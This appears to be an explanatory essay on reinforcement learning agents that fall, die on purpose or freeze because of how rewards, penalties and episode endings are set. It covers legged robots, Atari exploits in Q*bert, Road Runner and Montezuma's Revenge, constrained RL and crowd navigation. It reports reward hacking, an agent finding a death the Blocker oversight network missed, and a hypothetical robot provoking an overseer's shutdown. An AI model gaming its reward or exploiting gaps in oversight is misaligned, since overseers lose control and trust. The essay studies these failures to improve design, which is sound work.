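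Designers can't forbid standing, because a useful robot has to stand when told to. To encourage the robot to learn this, LeggedGym-Ex sets 40% of new commands to zero speed by default. The reward must therefore discourage standing only when the robot has been told to move. A speed reward can do this only if moving as commanded earns enough more than standing still to outweigh the risk of falling. At a commanded speed of 0.5 meters per second, the difference is narrow because a motionless robot still gets e^(−1), or 37%, of the full speed reward.

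### A reward function from 2026

Long lists of penalties are still in use. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, trained policies on up to 50 legged robots at once, including 31 bipeds and humanoids, and used what the policies had learned to improve the robots' designs. Each robot had to follow random commands to move and turn. The reward function includes three penalties on the feet:

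| Penalty | Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both feet in the air | 1 when the left and right foot of a pair are both off the ground | 1.0 |
| Slipping | squared horizontal speed of a foot in contact with the ground | 0.1 |
| Stamping | squared downward speed of a foot | 0.2 |

The program averages each quantity over the feet or pairs of feet. A biped that jumps therefore loses 1 point on every step it spends in the air. If both its feet are moving down, it loses another 0.2 points at 1 meter per second or 0.8 at 2 meters per second, because the penalty grows with the square of the speed.

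None of these terms can be positive, so they add to an agent's incentive to fall early in training. But the results offer some evidence that the rewards in this system don't go far below zero. In one test, Bohlinger and Peters exaggerated the design changes their method had found eightfold, which made the robots nearly impossible to control. Compared with the standard design, the average return fell from 30.4 to 0.0 for a humanoid and from 19.7 to 0.0 for a six-legged robot called Golem. A reward floor at zero would produce this result, but very short episodes could also keep the total penalty small.

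The training schedule probably also helps. Each robot starts with its standard design, and the program introduces more unusual bodies only as performance improves. When a policy is first tried on an awkward body, falling forfeits more reward if the policy can already walk than if it has never walked.

A single set of reward weights may suit some robots better than others. A small biped and a heavy hexapod move their feet at different speeds, so the balance between reward and penalty can differ even if they follow a command equally well. A designer who checks only the average reward could miss one robot that gets a higher return by falling than by staying upright.

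### Endings that designers impose

Designers did not want the falls described so far, but they also end episodes on purpose to shape what an agent learns. In LeggedGym-Ex, they can choose body parts that end the episode on contact. A robot that falls over then returns to its starting pose and practices walking again, instead of spending the rest of the 20-second episode on the floor.

A method called Constraints as Terminations, which LeggedGym-Ex supports, applies the same idea to limits such as a maximum torque. A violation ends the episode with probability δ, which is higher for larger violations. The designer doesn't have to choose the size of the penalty, because the penalty is the future reward that the robot stands to lose.

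If a robot earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, the steps after the current one are worth 99 points. A single violation with δ = 0.1 lowers the return by 9.9 points on average. A robot that commits such a violation on every step has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9, instead of 100. It would have to earn nearly 11 points per step to match the return of a robot that never commits one.

A robot can still gain from smaller violations. At δ = 0.01 the return is about 50, so a robot that doubles its reward by slightly exceeding the limit on every step earns a little more than one that stays within it. A designer who needs the limit never to be exceeded has to make δ rise steeply with the size of the violation.

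The method encourages violations if the rewards are negative. A robot that loses 1 point per step stands to lose 99 more, so the same violation with δ = 0.1 saves it 9.9 points on average. It would learn to exceed its torque limit for the same reason that Kobayashi's hanging robot learned to overload its motors. Constraints as Terminations therefore depends on one of the repairs that keep the total reward positive.

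A human overseer who stops a robot creates similar incentives, but the rule behind the stop is harder to learn. A person might let a delivery robot bump into furniture twice and switch it off after the third bump. The third bump may produce the same sensor readings as the first, so a learner that considers only the current state can't tell why only the third ended the episode. Giving it a count of recent bumps would help.

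What the robot does with this knowledge again depends on the sign of its reward. It gains by avoiding the third bump if it earns points for deliveries, but if it mostly loses points for time and energy, it gains by bumping into things quickly until the overseer steps in. If the overseer then watched more closely and stopped the robot sooner, that would only make it easier for the robot to end the episode.

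Designers can also end episodes that have become unproductive, such as when a robot is stuck in a corner. This saves computing time, but the cutoff depends on the agent's behavior, so the agent can learn to trigger it. Suppose a robot loses 0.1 points per step and the program ends any episode with no progress for 50 steps. Without discounting, the robot loses 5 points by standing still. If it would lose 10 points on average by trying, it scores higher by standing still until the program ends the episode.

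Treating the cut as a truncation fixes this, because standing still then no longer cancels the penalties the robot expects. A cut made because the robot has broken something should instead be treated as a termination, because the designer wants the loss of future reward to count. The stopping rule may be the same in both cases, so the designer has to record why each episode ended.

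## Lost lives and deliberate deaths in Atari games

Many Atari games give the player several lives, so anyone training an agent on them must decide whether losing one ends the episode. The games usually don't deduct points for a lost life. If the episode continues until the game is over, the agent reappears after dying and keeps collecting rewards, so it may lose very little by dying. The alternative, known as the life-loss signal, is to end the episode at every lost life, so that an agent that dies forfeits all the reward it could still have collected.

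As with other early endings, the signal discourages dying only if the rewards are mostly positive, which they are in nearly all Atari games.

Agents have learned to die on purpose in at least three games: Montezuma's Revenge, Road Runner and Q*bert. The deaths saved time or earned points but didn't help the agents escape a penalty, so these cases only loosely fit the pattern of quitting to avoid a bad outcome.

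### What a life is worth to a learner

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step, each life lasts 300 steps, and the game starts with three lives. Losing a life at the start lowers the final score from 900 to 600. But the agent continues with its next life, so it loses the last 300 steps of the game, and discounting makes distant steps count for little.

| Discount factor | Return with three lives | Return with two lives | Cost of a life |
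|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.99 | 99.76 | 0.23 |
| 0.997 | 311 | 278 | 33 |
| 0.999 | 594 | 451 | 142 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 900 | 600 | 300 |

Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond The Rainbow* that a discount factor of 0.99 was standard for many years. They used 0.997 for their own agent, and Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) managed to train with 0.999 in *Observe and Look Further*. At 0.99, a life is worth a third of the score but only about 0.2% of the agent's discounted return.

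With the life-loss signal and the same discount factor, the agent expects about 95 points from the 300 steps of its current life and nothing after that. It would therefore lose all 95 points by dying at once, whereas without the signal it would lose almost none.

### How the signal affects scores

The 2015 version of DQN, which made Atari games a standard test for reinforcement learning, treated each lost life as the end of an episode during training. The program marked the episode's end in the agent's stored experience and continued the game without restarting it. When the designers measured the agent's score, it played whole games.

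The original paper said little about this choice. In *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) found it essential when they tried to reproduce the results. They trained agents with and without the signal on two games. In Breakout, the agent with the signal improved much faster. The agent without it reached similar scores about halfway through training, but its scores varied much more. In Seaquest, which has longer episodes and more moving objects, the agent with the signal did significantly better throughout.

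Roderick and colleagues also pointed out a theoretical problem with Breakout, where each life starts with the bricks left by the previous one, so the starting state of an "episode" depends on how well the agent has been playing. They still thought the extra information was reasonable, because they found it "difficult to imagine" a situation where the best policy would be to lose a life.

Montezuma's Revenge had already provided evidence that treating every death as final can lower an agent's score. The player explores a maze of rooms full of ladders, keys and creatures, and points are rare. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) trained an agent that received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. When some of its actions were repeated at random, it averaged 142.5 points if each death was treated as final and 1,127 if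 not. They describe the evidence as anecdotal. For the game without randomness, they list the same average, 273.7, under both rules, which may be a copying error.

The life-loss signal could discourage exploration by making an agent avoid deaths that would lose it few points. Suppose an agent can collect 5 points by staying where it is safe, or try a jump that succeeds 30% of the time and leads to 12 points. With the signal, the jump returns an average of 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 points, so staying is better. If the game continues after a failed jump, the agent can still collect the safe points, which are worth perhaps 4.5 after the delay. The jump then returns an average of 3.6 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 6.75 points, which is better than staying.

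In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a paper about the emulator that most researchers use for Atari games, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) recommended ending episodes only when the game is over. They acknowledged that this rule often makes it hard for an agent to learn the significance of losing a life. But they wanted to test agents that could learn without hints specific to one kind of game, such as a count of lives. They also cited the poor result in Montezuma's Revenge.

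The recommendation soon became the default in *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), a software framework for this kind of research. The published versions of all four of its agents had used the life-loss signal. When the researchers compared training with and without the signal, over five runs each, it improved scores in some of the simpler games. The choice sometimes made a large difference, though the effect was smaller for DQN than for a newer agent. The researchers noted that the signal can hurt in other games because the agent never learns what happens after it loses a life.

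In a more recent comparison, Clark and colleagues use the term "life information" for an arrangement like DQN's, in which the game continues after a lost life but the loss is recorded as an ending for the learner. They distinguish this from restarting the game after every death, which would keep the agent from practicing later stages with its remaining lives. The table shows their agent's average scores after training on 200 million frames.

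| Game | Without life information | With life information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 168,340 | 445,827 | 2.6 |
| Double Dunk | 23 | 23 | 1.0 |
| Name This Game | 27,917 | 28,834 | 1.0 |
| Phoenix | 427,481 | 589,662 | 1.4 |
| Q*bert | 42,927 | 130,348 | 3.0 |

Double Dunk, a basketball game, has no lives, so life information should have no effect on its scores. In Q*bert, changing a single setting tripled the score of an otherwise identical agent, a larger gain than many new algorithms achieve. Clark and colleagues conclude that scores with life information are not comparable with scores without it.

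Clark and colleagues follow the recommendation in their main results, with both life information and restarts switched off. But practice still varies, and they had to train their own agent with life information to compare it fairly with PQN, a faster competing algorithm that was trained that way.

### Dying as a shortcut in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, a player who dies reappears at the entrance of the room. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports that one of its agents learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to return to a room's entrance more quickly.

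Suppose the agent has picked up a key and can earn 10 points once it is back at the entrance. Walking back takes 60 steps, while dying and reappearing there takes 10 steps. At γ = 0.99, walking returns 10 × 0.99⁶⁰ = 5.47, and dying returns 10 × 0.99¹⁰ = 9.04. Dying is better if the lost life is worth less than 3.57 points to the agent. With the life-loss signal, dying would return nothing, so the agent would walk.

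The training method, Go-Explore, probably strengthened this preference. It keeps an archive of places the agent has reached, with the best route to each, and has the agent return to one of them before exploring further. In this game, the archive identified a place by its level, room and position and the keys the agent held, but did not record how many lives were left. Go-Explore replaces a stored route when it finds one that is shorter or scores higher, so a route that lost four lives to save time could replace a slower one that lost none.

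The agent often reached the treasure room at the end of the level with no spare lives. A bug in the emulator stops a player on the last life from going on to the next level, so sacrificing lives could keep the agent from advancing. The researchers then ended the episode at the first death, which meant the agent had to complete the whole route on one life. It averaged 97,728 points after training on 12 billion frames.

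This success seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the life-loss signal hurt performance in the same game. The agents' different exploration methods may explain the discrepancy. Bellemare and colleagues' agent lost all future exploration bonuses when it died. Go-Explore keeps its archive after a death and can head for the same place in the next episode, so dying sets the search back little even when it ends the episode.

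### Dying for points in Road Runner

In Road Runner, a coyote chases the player along a desert road. The player starts with three lives and scores by eating seeds and steel shot and by destroying the coyote, according to the Farama Foundation's *Road Runner* page. The player loses a life when caught by the coyote or when they collide with a truck, a land mine or a falling rock.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a "Score Exploit" that agents were already known to discover in Road Runner. By dying at the right moment on the first level, an agent repeats part of that level and earns more points than it would on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Bellemare and colleagues had listed Road Runner among eight games in which simple random exploration finds a way to maximize the score without achieving the game's stated objective. That category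 is broader than deliberate death, so the other seven games may not involve it.

Suppose an agent with three lives earns L points on its first pass through level one, can repeat a part of that level worth 20 points by dying, and earns m points per life on level two. If it dies twice near the end of level one, replays the 20-point part each time, and uses its last life on level two, it earns L + 40 + m. If it goes straight on and uses all three lives on level two, it earns L + 3m. The exploit therefore earns more when m is less than 20.

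| Points per life on level two | Dying twice to replay | Going straight on |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | L + 45 | L + 15 |
| 20 | L + 60 | L + 60 |
| 60 | L + 100 | L + 180 |

The agent should replay level one if it earns fewer than 20 points per life on level two, and go on if it earns more. But an agent that keeps replaying level one may never get good enough at level two to earn that many. Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum and say that a human player would never get stuck in it.

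The agent gains reward by dying, because continuing to level two would have brought it fewer positive rewards, though no negative ones. It dies to keep playing, unlike a robot that falls to stop its penalties.

### Trading lives for points in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while enemies give chase. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that repeatedly jumped off the edge when an enemy was right beside it, so that the enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life each time, but the kill earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat the move.

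The profit depends on how much of each life the agent gets back. Suppose a kill is worth e points and the game awards an extra life for every E points. Each death then returns e/E of a life, and an agent that starts with n lives can die about

n/(1 − e/E)

times before the game ends. With four lives, it can die eight times if each kill returns half a life. If each kill returns a whole life, the formula has no finite answer, and the agent can continue until the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues capped episodes at 25,000 steps, so a cycle that took 100 steps could repeat up to 250 times.

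The agent learned through an evolution strategy, which doesn't estimate the value of states, so discounting can't have caused this behavior by making the agent undervalue lives. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, had each play one episode, and combined the 50 that scored highest into the network for the next round. It compared scores for whole episodes, so losing a life counted against a copy by exactly the number of points it lost as a result. Copies that died repeatedly still scored well because the game kept replacing their lives.

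The researchers had left out the life-loss rule, which ends an episode at the first death, so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. The rule would have made the cycle impossible, but it would also have ruled out any useful strategy that accepts one death in exchange for a better position later.

Like the Road Runner exploit, this one gains points rather than avoiding a penalty. The paper's most striking Q*bert result, an average score of 263,242, came instead from a bug in the game. The agent exploited the bug in only some of its test games, so the standard deviation was 433,050.

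### Explicit penalties for dying

The life-loss signal removes the incentive in both Road Runner and Q*bert, because nothing the agent earns after its first death counts. Designers who want later lives to count can instead subtract points for each death, but the penalty must be large enough. In the Road Runner example, an agent that earns 5 points per life on level two gains 15 by replaying, so the penalty for each death on level one must be more than 15.

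Many Atari agents cannot receive such a penalty, because their designers clip every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep learning stable. As Pohlen and colleagues point out, clipping can change which policy is best. In Bowling, for example, knocking down one pin counts as much as knocking down ten. Clipping also limits the penalty for dying to −1, so it can never cancel more than one ordinary reward.

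A penalty for losing a life can also fail if the agent is rewarded for gaining one. In Super Mario Galaxy, which is not an Atari game, Clark and colleagues gave their agent −1 for losing a life and +1 for gaining one, along with rewards for progress through the level. The agent learned to complete the game's final level consistently. But in Q*bert, the same rule would give −1 for each planned death and +1 for the replacement life. The penalty and bonus would nearly cancel, and the agent would keep the points for killing the enemy. Without the bonus, the penalty would still have to outweigh the reward for the kill to deter these deaths.

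If the penalty is too large, the agent may do better by not playing. In Breakout, the ball stays put until the player releases it. Suppose a beginner breaks 0.6 bricks per ball on average, each worth 1 point, and loses 1 point for dropping the ball. Releasing the ball returns −0.4 and waiting returns 0, so the beginner does better never releasing it. The life-loss signal avoids this problem, because dropping the ball returns 0 and releasing it still returns 0.6.

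Agents sometimes get stuck this way without a death penalty. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that agents could stall for a long time because they didn't press the fire button that starts or restarts some games. Their stored experience then filled with useless records of waiting. These agents had no loss to avoid, so they needed more exploration rather than a different reward.

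In Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues treated any death on level one as a catastrophe and set the penalty for it higher than the most the agent could earn in an episode, so that the agent could never gain by dying on purpose. They did not clip the rewards in this game. The agent died far less often than one with no penalty, but its death rate did not appear to be falling to zero. At unpredictable times during training, it also got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly, which greatly reduced its return.

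Researchers investigated a similar failure in Pong, where moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe. They measured how often an agent that had mastered the game still attempted this.

| How the agent chose actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, following its policy's probabilities | 0.012 per episode | 0.003 per episode |
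| Always the most probable action | 0.079 per episode | 0 |

The attempts became rarer only when learning stopped, which suggests that the agent was forgetting. Once it avoided the forbidden area, it had few recent examples of the penalty to learn from, so further training on other situations could change its behavior there. During training, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to 0.3. A larger penalty would not fix the forgetting, because the agent learns nothing from the penalty while avoiding it.

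### Blocking fatal moves

Saunders and colleagues mainly tested a way to stop the agent from making fatal moves. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a move that was about to cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over for the rest of training.

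The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where catastrophes were easy to recognize. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one previously trained to seek out the forbidden area.

Deaths were harder to prevent in Road Runner. The first Blocker kept them rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had found a new version of the exploit, in which it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably failed to detect the danger because this position looked unlike its training examples.

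The penalty could not help in this case, because the agent received it only when the Blocker stopped a move. If the Blocker missed a death, the agent received no penalty and could still earn reward by replaying part of the level. The Blocker stopped most deaths, but the agent's random exploration eventually found one that it missed.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training examples and trained it again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight. At that rate, the agent would still die 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

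Blocking also requires more human time as catastrophes become rarer. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours of watching, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per example. It took so little time because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden area. An agent that had already learned to avoid the area would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same number of examples would take 110 days. For falls from ledges in Montezuma's Revenge, the estimate is at least a year, because an agent may need 100 million frames to encounter them in every room.

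## Freezing, hiding and waiting under heavy penalties

If moving risks an accident and standing still doesn't, a large enough penalty for accidents makes standing still the best policy. Many robots and game-playing agents can avoid the penalty this way, but an agent in Road Runner can't, because the coyote catches it if it stops.

Agents also stop moving for other reasons, and each needs a different remedy. A few accidents early in training can make an agent stop exploring before it has learned to avoid them. Discounting can make it worthwhile to delay an action that carries a penalty. In a crowd, a robot may stop because its predictions about the people around it leave no safe path.

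### The penalty at which doing nothing is best

Suppose a robot gains R points for completing a task and loses C points for an accident, which ends the attempt. The chance of an accident is q, and doing nothing returns 0. An attempt then returns an average of

(1 − q)R − qC

so doing nothing is better when

C > R(1 − q)/q

For a task worth 10 points, the threshold depends heavily on the robot's skill:

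| Chance of an accident | Penalty above which doing nothing is better |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 30% | 23 |
| 10% | 90 |
| 1% | 990 |

The same condition means that trying is worthwhile only if the accident rate is below R/(R + C). With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 100, that threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. A robot that has accidents on 5% of its attempts gains an average of 4.5 points per attempt, while a beginner with a 30% accident rate loses 23. A language model that can decline to answer faces a similar threshold.

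The threshold is lower for longer tasks because the risk accumulates. If each step carries a 0.5% chance of an accident, the total risk is 4.9% over ten steps and 26% over 60. With the same penalty of 100, the robot should attempt a ten-step task, for which the threshold is about 194, but not a 60-step task, for which it is about 28.

Designers can also penalize inaction. If the robot loses W points for doing nothing for a whole episode, the threshold rises to (R(1 − q) + W)/q. For the beginner with a 30% accident rate and an accident penalty of 100, W must be more than 23 to make trying worthwhile. But if W were larger than C, the robot would score higher by having an accident at once than by standing still, like the walking robots that gained by falling.

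Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, write that an agent learns unsafe behavior if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Their test task shows how narrow the range between the two can be. An agent starts in the middle of a square and has 20 steps to find a goal about 0.64 units away. On every step it loses points equal to its distance from the goal, plus 10 more if it is in a hazard zone.

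An agent that never moves loses 12.7 points over the 20 steps, while one that makes a direct trip loses about 1.1. One step in a hazard zone raises the trip's loss to 11.1 points, which is still better than not moving, but two steps raise it to 21.1. An agent that explores clumsily can therefore do worse than one that never moves.

Grbic and Risi's solution was a second neural network that can suppress the agent's actions near a hazard and substitute its own. They evolved this network over many generations, then kept it fixed while the agent learned to reach different goals. The agent could explore without entering the hazard zones, so it no longer had to learn caution from penalties. Evolving the network still required many safety violations.

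### Cost limits and self-adjusting penalties

To choose the collision penalty C, a designer must decide how many deliveries are worth one collision. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a cost limit instead. The program counts safety costs separately from rewards, for example 1 for each collision, and looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose average cost stays within the limit.

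A common way to enforce the limit is to subtract the cost, multiplied by a number λ (lambda), from the reward. This multiplier acts as a penalty that adjusts itself. After each round of training, the program updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (average cost − limit))

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below.

The do-nothing threshold still applies, with λ in place of C. The beginner that has an accident on 30% of its attempts at a task worth 10 points does best by standing still when λ is above 23. Suppose the limit is 0.1 accidents per episode. While the agent stands still, it has no accidents, so λ falls by 0.1α per round until trying becomes worthwhile again. When the agent tries, it averages 0.3 accidents per episode and λ rises by 0.2α. As a result, λ stays near 23 and the agent tries in about one round out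 of three. If practice lowers its accident rate below 10%, it can try every time.

A limit of zero removes this chance to practice. The average cost can never be below zero, so the multiplier λ can rise but never fall. Once λ passes the threshold, it stays above it, even if the agent stands still and has no costs.

An agent may have frozen to avoid penalties in a simulated car race reported in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021). Each step with a skidding wheel counted as one violation, and the limit was zero. The agent, trained with a self-adjusting penalty multiplier, had an average return of −3.2 after both 200,000 and one million steps, worse than the 3.9 from random actions. It skidded in about 101 training episodes during the first 200,000 steps and in none during the next 800,000.

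A zero limit doesn't always have this effect. Another constrained algorithm, FOCOPS, reached a return of 23.4 in the same race with an average cost of only 0.8. It skidded in 581 training episodes, so it had much more experience of driving close to a skid.

Ma and colleagues also tested a different kind of penalty weight. Their agent plans with a learned model of its environment, and the model can be wrong about unfamiliar situations. The program therefore adds a charge to each predicted cost:

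predicted cost + κ × uncertainty

A larger κ (kappa) makes the agent more averse to situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. Ma and colleagues fixed κ at 0, 0.1, 1 or 10 in the car race and in a running task with a speed limit. The two lowest values led to many violations. At 10, the agent often failed to learn to earn reward at all, probably because the penalty kept it away from the situations it had to visit to reduce that uncertainty.

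To address this, they adjusted κ with the same kind of rule as λ. In the running task, the resulting agent reached a return of 1,456 after 100 training episodes and broke the speed limit in fewer than two of them. The agent with the self-adjusting multiplier needed ten times as much training for a similar return and broke the limit in 108 episodes. When the limit is zero, as in the car race, the rule cannot lower κ, so the starting value matters. Ma and colleagues chose that value with a preliminary search.

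### When early accidents end exploration

An agent has to estimate its accident rate from experience. Suppose the true rate is 5%, success earns 10 points and an accident loses 100, so each attempt gains 4.5 points on average. A simple learner divides its accidents by its attempts and stops trying once the result exceeds the break-even rate of 9.1%. If it has an accident in any of its first ten attempts, its estimate is at least 10% and it stops. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

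An agent that overestimates the danger of an action stops trying it and never discovers the mistake, whereas an agent that underestimates the danger keeps trying and corrects its estimate. A few unlucky accidents at the start can therefore do more lasting harm than a lucky run.

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, showed an agent freezing in a grid world where it has to cross an island to reach a goal. Stepping into the water brings a penalty and ends the episode. The island came in four versions, so the agent could not just memorize a route. A standard DQN agent explored at first, then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until it reached the limit of 100 steps. It had no action for staying in place, so this was the closest it could get to standing still.

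The agent's value estimates were low everywhere, even far from the water. When the researchers let the agent observe each square's distance from the nearest water, it learned to give low values to squares at the water's edge and high values to safer ones. It then explored more of the island and reached the goal. The rewards had not changed, so the first agent had been stuck in a poor policy rather than following the best one.

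Researchers have tried to counter the lasting influence of early experience, known as primacy bias, by resetting an agent's network during training. When Mani and colleagues tried this on a DQN agent, the agent had many more failures and did not perform much better. A reset makes the agent explore again, but it also erases some of what the agent has learned about danger.

They found a more extreme case in a simulated robot hand with 24 joints that had to turn a pen to a given angle. Dropping the pen had a cost of 1 and could happen only once per episode. A cost limit of 0.1 therefore allows roughly one drop in ten episodes, and a limit of 0.01 roughly one in a hundred. The agent learned with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which is designed to satisfy the limit at every update. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also turned it less well. At 0.01, the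 agent learned nothing about the task and kept the hand still.

Mani and colleagues attribute the agent's stillness to the penalties it received early in training. The strict limit, which allows a dropped pen in only one episode in a hundred, could also explain this by itself. An agent early in training drops the pen far more often than that, so it can meet the limit only by holding still.

Their remedy gives the agent a learned version of the distance to the water. After each episode, the program labels every state with the number of steps until an accident, if one occurred. A separate network learns to predict these numbers from the agent's recent experience. For each state, it outputs the probability that an accident is one step away, two steps away and so on. The agent receives these probabilities as part of its observations. The reward and the cost limit stay the same.

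The table compares CPO with and without these predictions, averaged over five runs. The last two columns show the accidents or costs during training.

| Task | Performance, CPO | Performance, with predictions | Accidents or cost, CPO | Accidents or cost, with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving in traffic | 9% success | 47% success | 2,715 | 1,997 |
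| Reaching a goal among hazards | 6.25 | 11.63 | 1.61 per 100 steps | 1.49 per 100 steps |
| Pressing buttons in order | 0.91 | 2.21 | 1.64 per 100 steps | 1.53 per 100 steps |

The predictions also improved the average performance of three other constrained algorithms on all four tasks. Results varied widely between runs, especially in driving. More importantly, the pen results come from a cost limit of 0.1, which the researchers chose because agents with a limit of zero learned nothing. The table therefore doesn't show whether the predictions would have helped the hand that stopped moving at a limit of 0.01.

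The method also misses danger when an accident is already unavoidable but still far off, because the network predicts only a short way ahead, 40 or 80 steps in these experiments.

### Putting off a penalty

At a discount factor γ of 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its full size, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. An agent that must incur a penalty at some point can therefore raise its return by delaying it.

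Delay usually leaves an agent worse off, because it postpones the reward as well as the penalties. If a robot loses 5 points on the way to a target and gains 10 on arrival, waiting shrinks the discounted value of both by the same factor, so the net gain is smaller. But if the reward comes at a fixed time no matter how early the robot arrives, waiting shrinks only the penalties.

In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem when training a four-legged robot to reach a target up to 5 meters away within six seconds. The robot earned the main reward only for being near the target during the last second. Penalties for torque, collisions and abrupt movements applied throughout and were larger when the robot walked. The policy learned to stand still until the last moment and then run.

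A simplified version with 50 steps per second and a discount factor of γ = 0.99 shows why. Walking to the target takes two seconds and loses 0.1 points per step, while running takes one second and loses 0.25 per step.

| Behavior | Total penalty | Discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Walk at once | 10 | 6.3 |
| Wait three seconds, then walk | 10 | 1.4 |
| Wait four seconds, then run | 12.5 | 1.3 |

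Running at the last moment has the largest total penalty but the smallest discounted one. The robot could time its run because its observations included the time remaining.

Removing the discount would fix the incentive, but Rudin and colleagues note that their learning algorithm needs a discount factor below 1 to remain stable. They instead added a small stall penalty, which applies when the robot moves slower than 0.1 meters per second while more than half a meter from the target. In the simplified version, a stall penalty of about 0.064 points per step makes walking immediately the best choice. This penalty can be smaller than the robot's loss on each step of walking because the stall penalties come early, when the discount barely reduces them.

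Rewarding only the final position still helped, because the robot could slow down before a jump or take a detour without losing reward. It crossed gaps of 1.2 meters with at least 95% success, compared with 0.15 meters for a robot trained to follow a constant speed command. To encourage exploration, Rudin and colleagues also rewarded movement toward the target early in training, then removed this bonus once the robot earned half the maximum reward for its final position.

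### Robots that halt before obstacles

Chen and colleagues trained a humanoid robot for parkour, but it stopped before stepping stones and balance beams. It never crossed them as long as it had only the ordinary reward for following a speed command, whereas a stall caused by discounting ends when the deadline approaches.

That reward was 2e^(−error²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly it shrinks as the speed error grows. Suppose σ is 0.5 meters per second and the command is 1 meter per second. A robot that crosses carefully at 0.4 meters per second earns 0.47 points per step, and one that stands still earns 0.04. If a fall loses 50 points, crossing is worth the extra 0.44 or so points per step only if the chance of falling is below 0.9% per step.

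Chen and colleagues' speed bonus added 1.5 points for every step where the robot moved forward at between 30% and 150% of the commanded speed. In the example, this raises the advantage of crossing to 1.94 points per step, so crossing is worthwhile up to a risk of about 3.9%. Because the range of speeds is wide, the robot can slow down to place its feet and still collect the full bonus.

A more common remedy is a reward for getting closer to a target position. Chen and colleagues couldn't use one for ordinary walking because their robot had no way to track its position. When they later trained it to climb and vault over boxes, they placed the target just beyond each box. The robot could see the box, so it didn't need to know its own position. The reward for approaching the target kept the robot from stalling in front of the box.

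Other parts of their training softened the consequences of early accidents. When a robot tipped too far, each step had only a 1% chance of ending the episode, which gave it about a hundred steps on average to regain its balance. A tenth of the simulated robots could also bump into things without ending the episode. Along with the speed bonus, these rules probably helped the robots practice on difficult ground early in training.

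*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets a collision penalty of 100 points for a four-legged robot built to run among obstacles. At each step, the robot earns points in proportion to its speed, up to 10 points at 4.5 meters per second. Running at 3 meters per second earns 6.7 points, so on these two terms alone, running at that speed is better than standing still as long as the robot collides on fewer than one step in 15. The robot also loses 20 points if it stands still far from the goal while facing away from it.

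The collision penalty was only one source of the robot's caution, because He and colleagues also trained a network to predict when the fast policy was likely to fail. When the predicted risk passed a threshold, a recovery policy took over and steered the robot toward the goal at a speed and in a direction that the network rated as safe. The robot reached 3.1 meters per second in tests, whereas earlier systems typically stayed below 1 meter per second to avoid collisions.

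### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot can also freeze without learning from penalties. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the freezing robot problem. A navigation program predicts where nearby people will go and looks for a path that avoids them. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the program rates every path forward as unsafe, even though a usable one typically exists. The robot then stops or takes unnecessary detours.

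Suppose the program rejects any path with more than a 10% chance of collision, and each person near the path adds an independent risk of 3%. The total risk is 8.7% with three people and 11.5% with four, so the robot stops when there are four. If people step aside and the true risk is 0.5% each, the robot could pass 20 people with a total risk of 9.5%.

Many researchers blamed freezing on uncertainty. Predictions of where people will be become vaguer the further ahead they extend, until the possible positions of a few people cover the whole room. These researchers therefore built more precise models of how individuals walk. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that precision is not enough, because a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder would leave no gap even if the program predicted everyone's path exactly.

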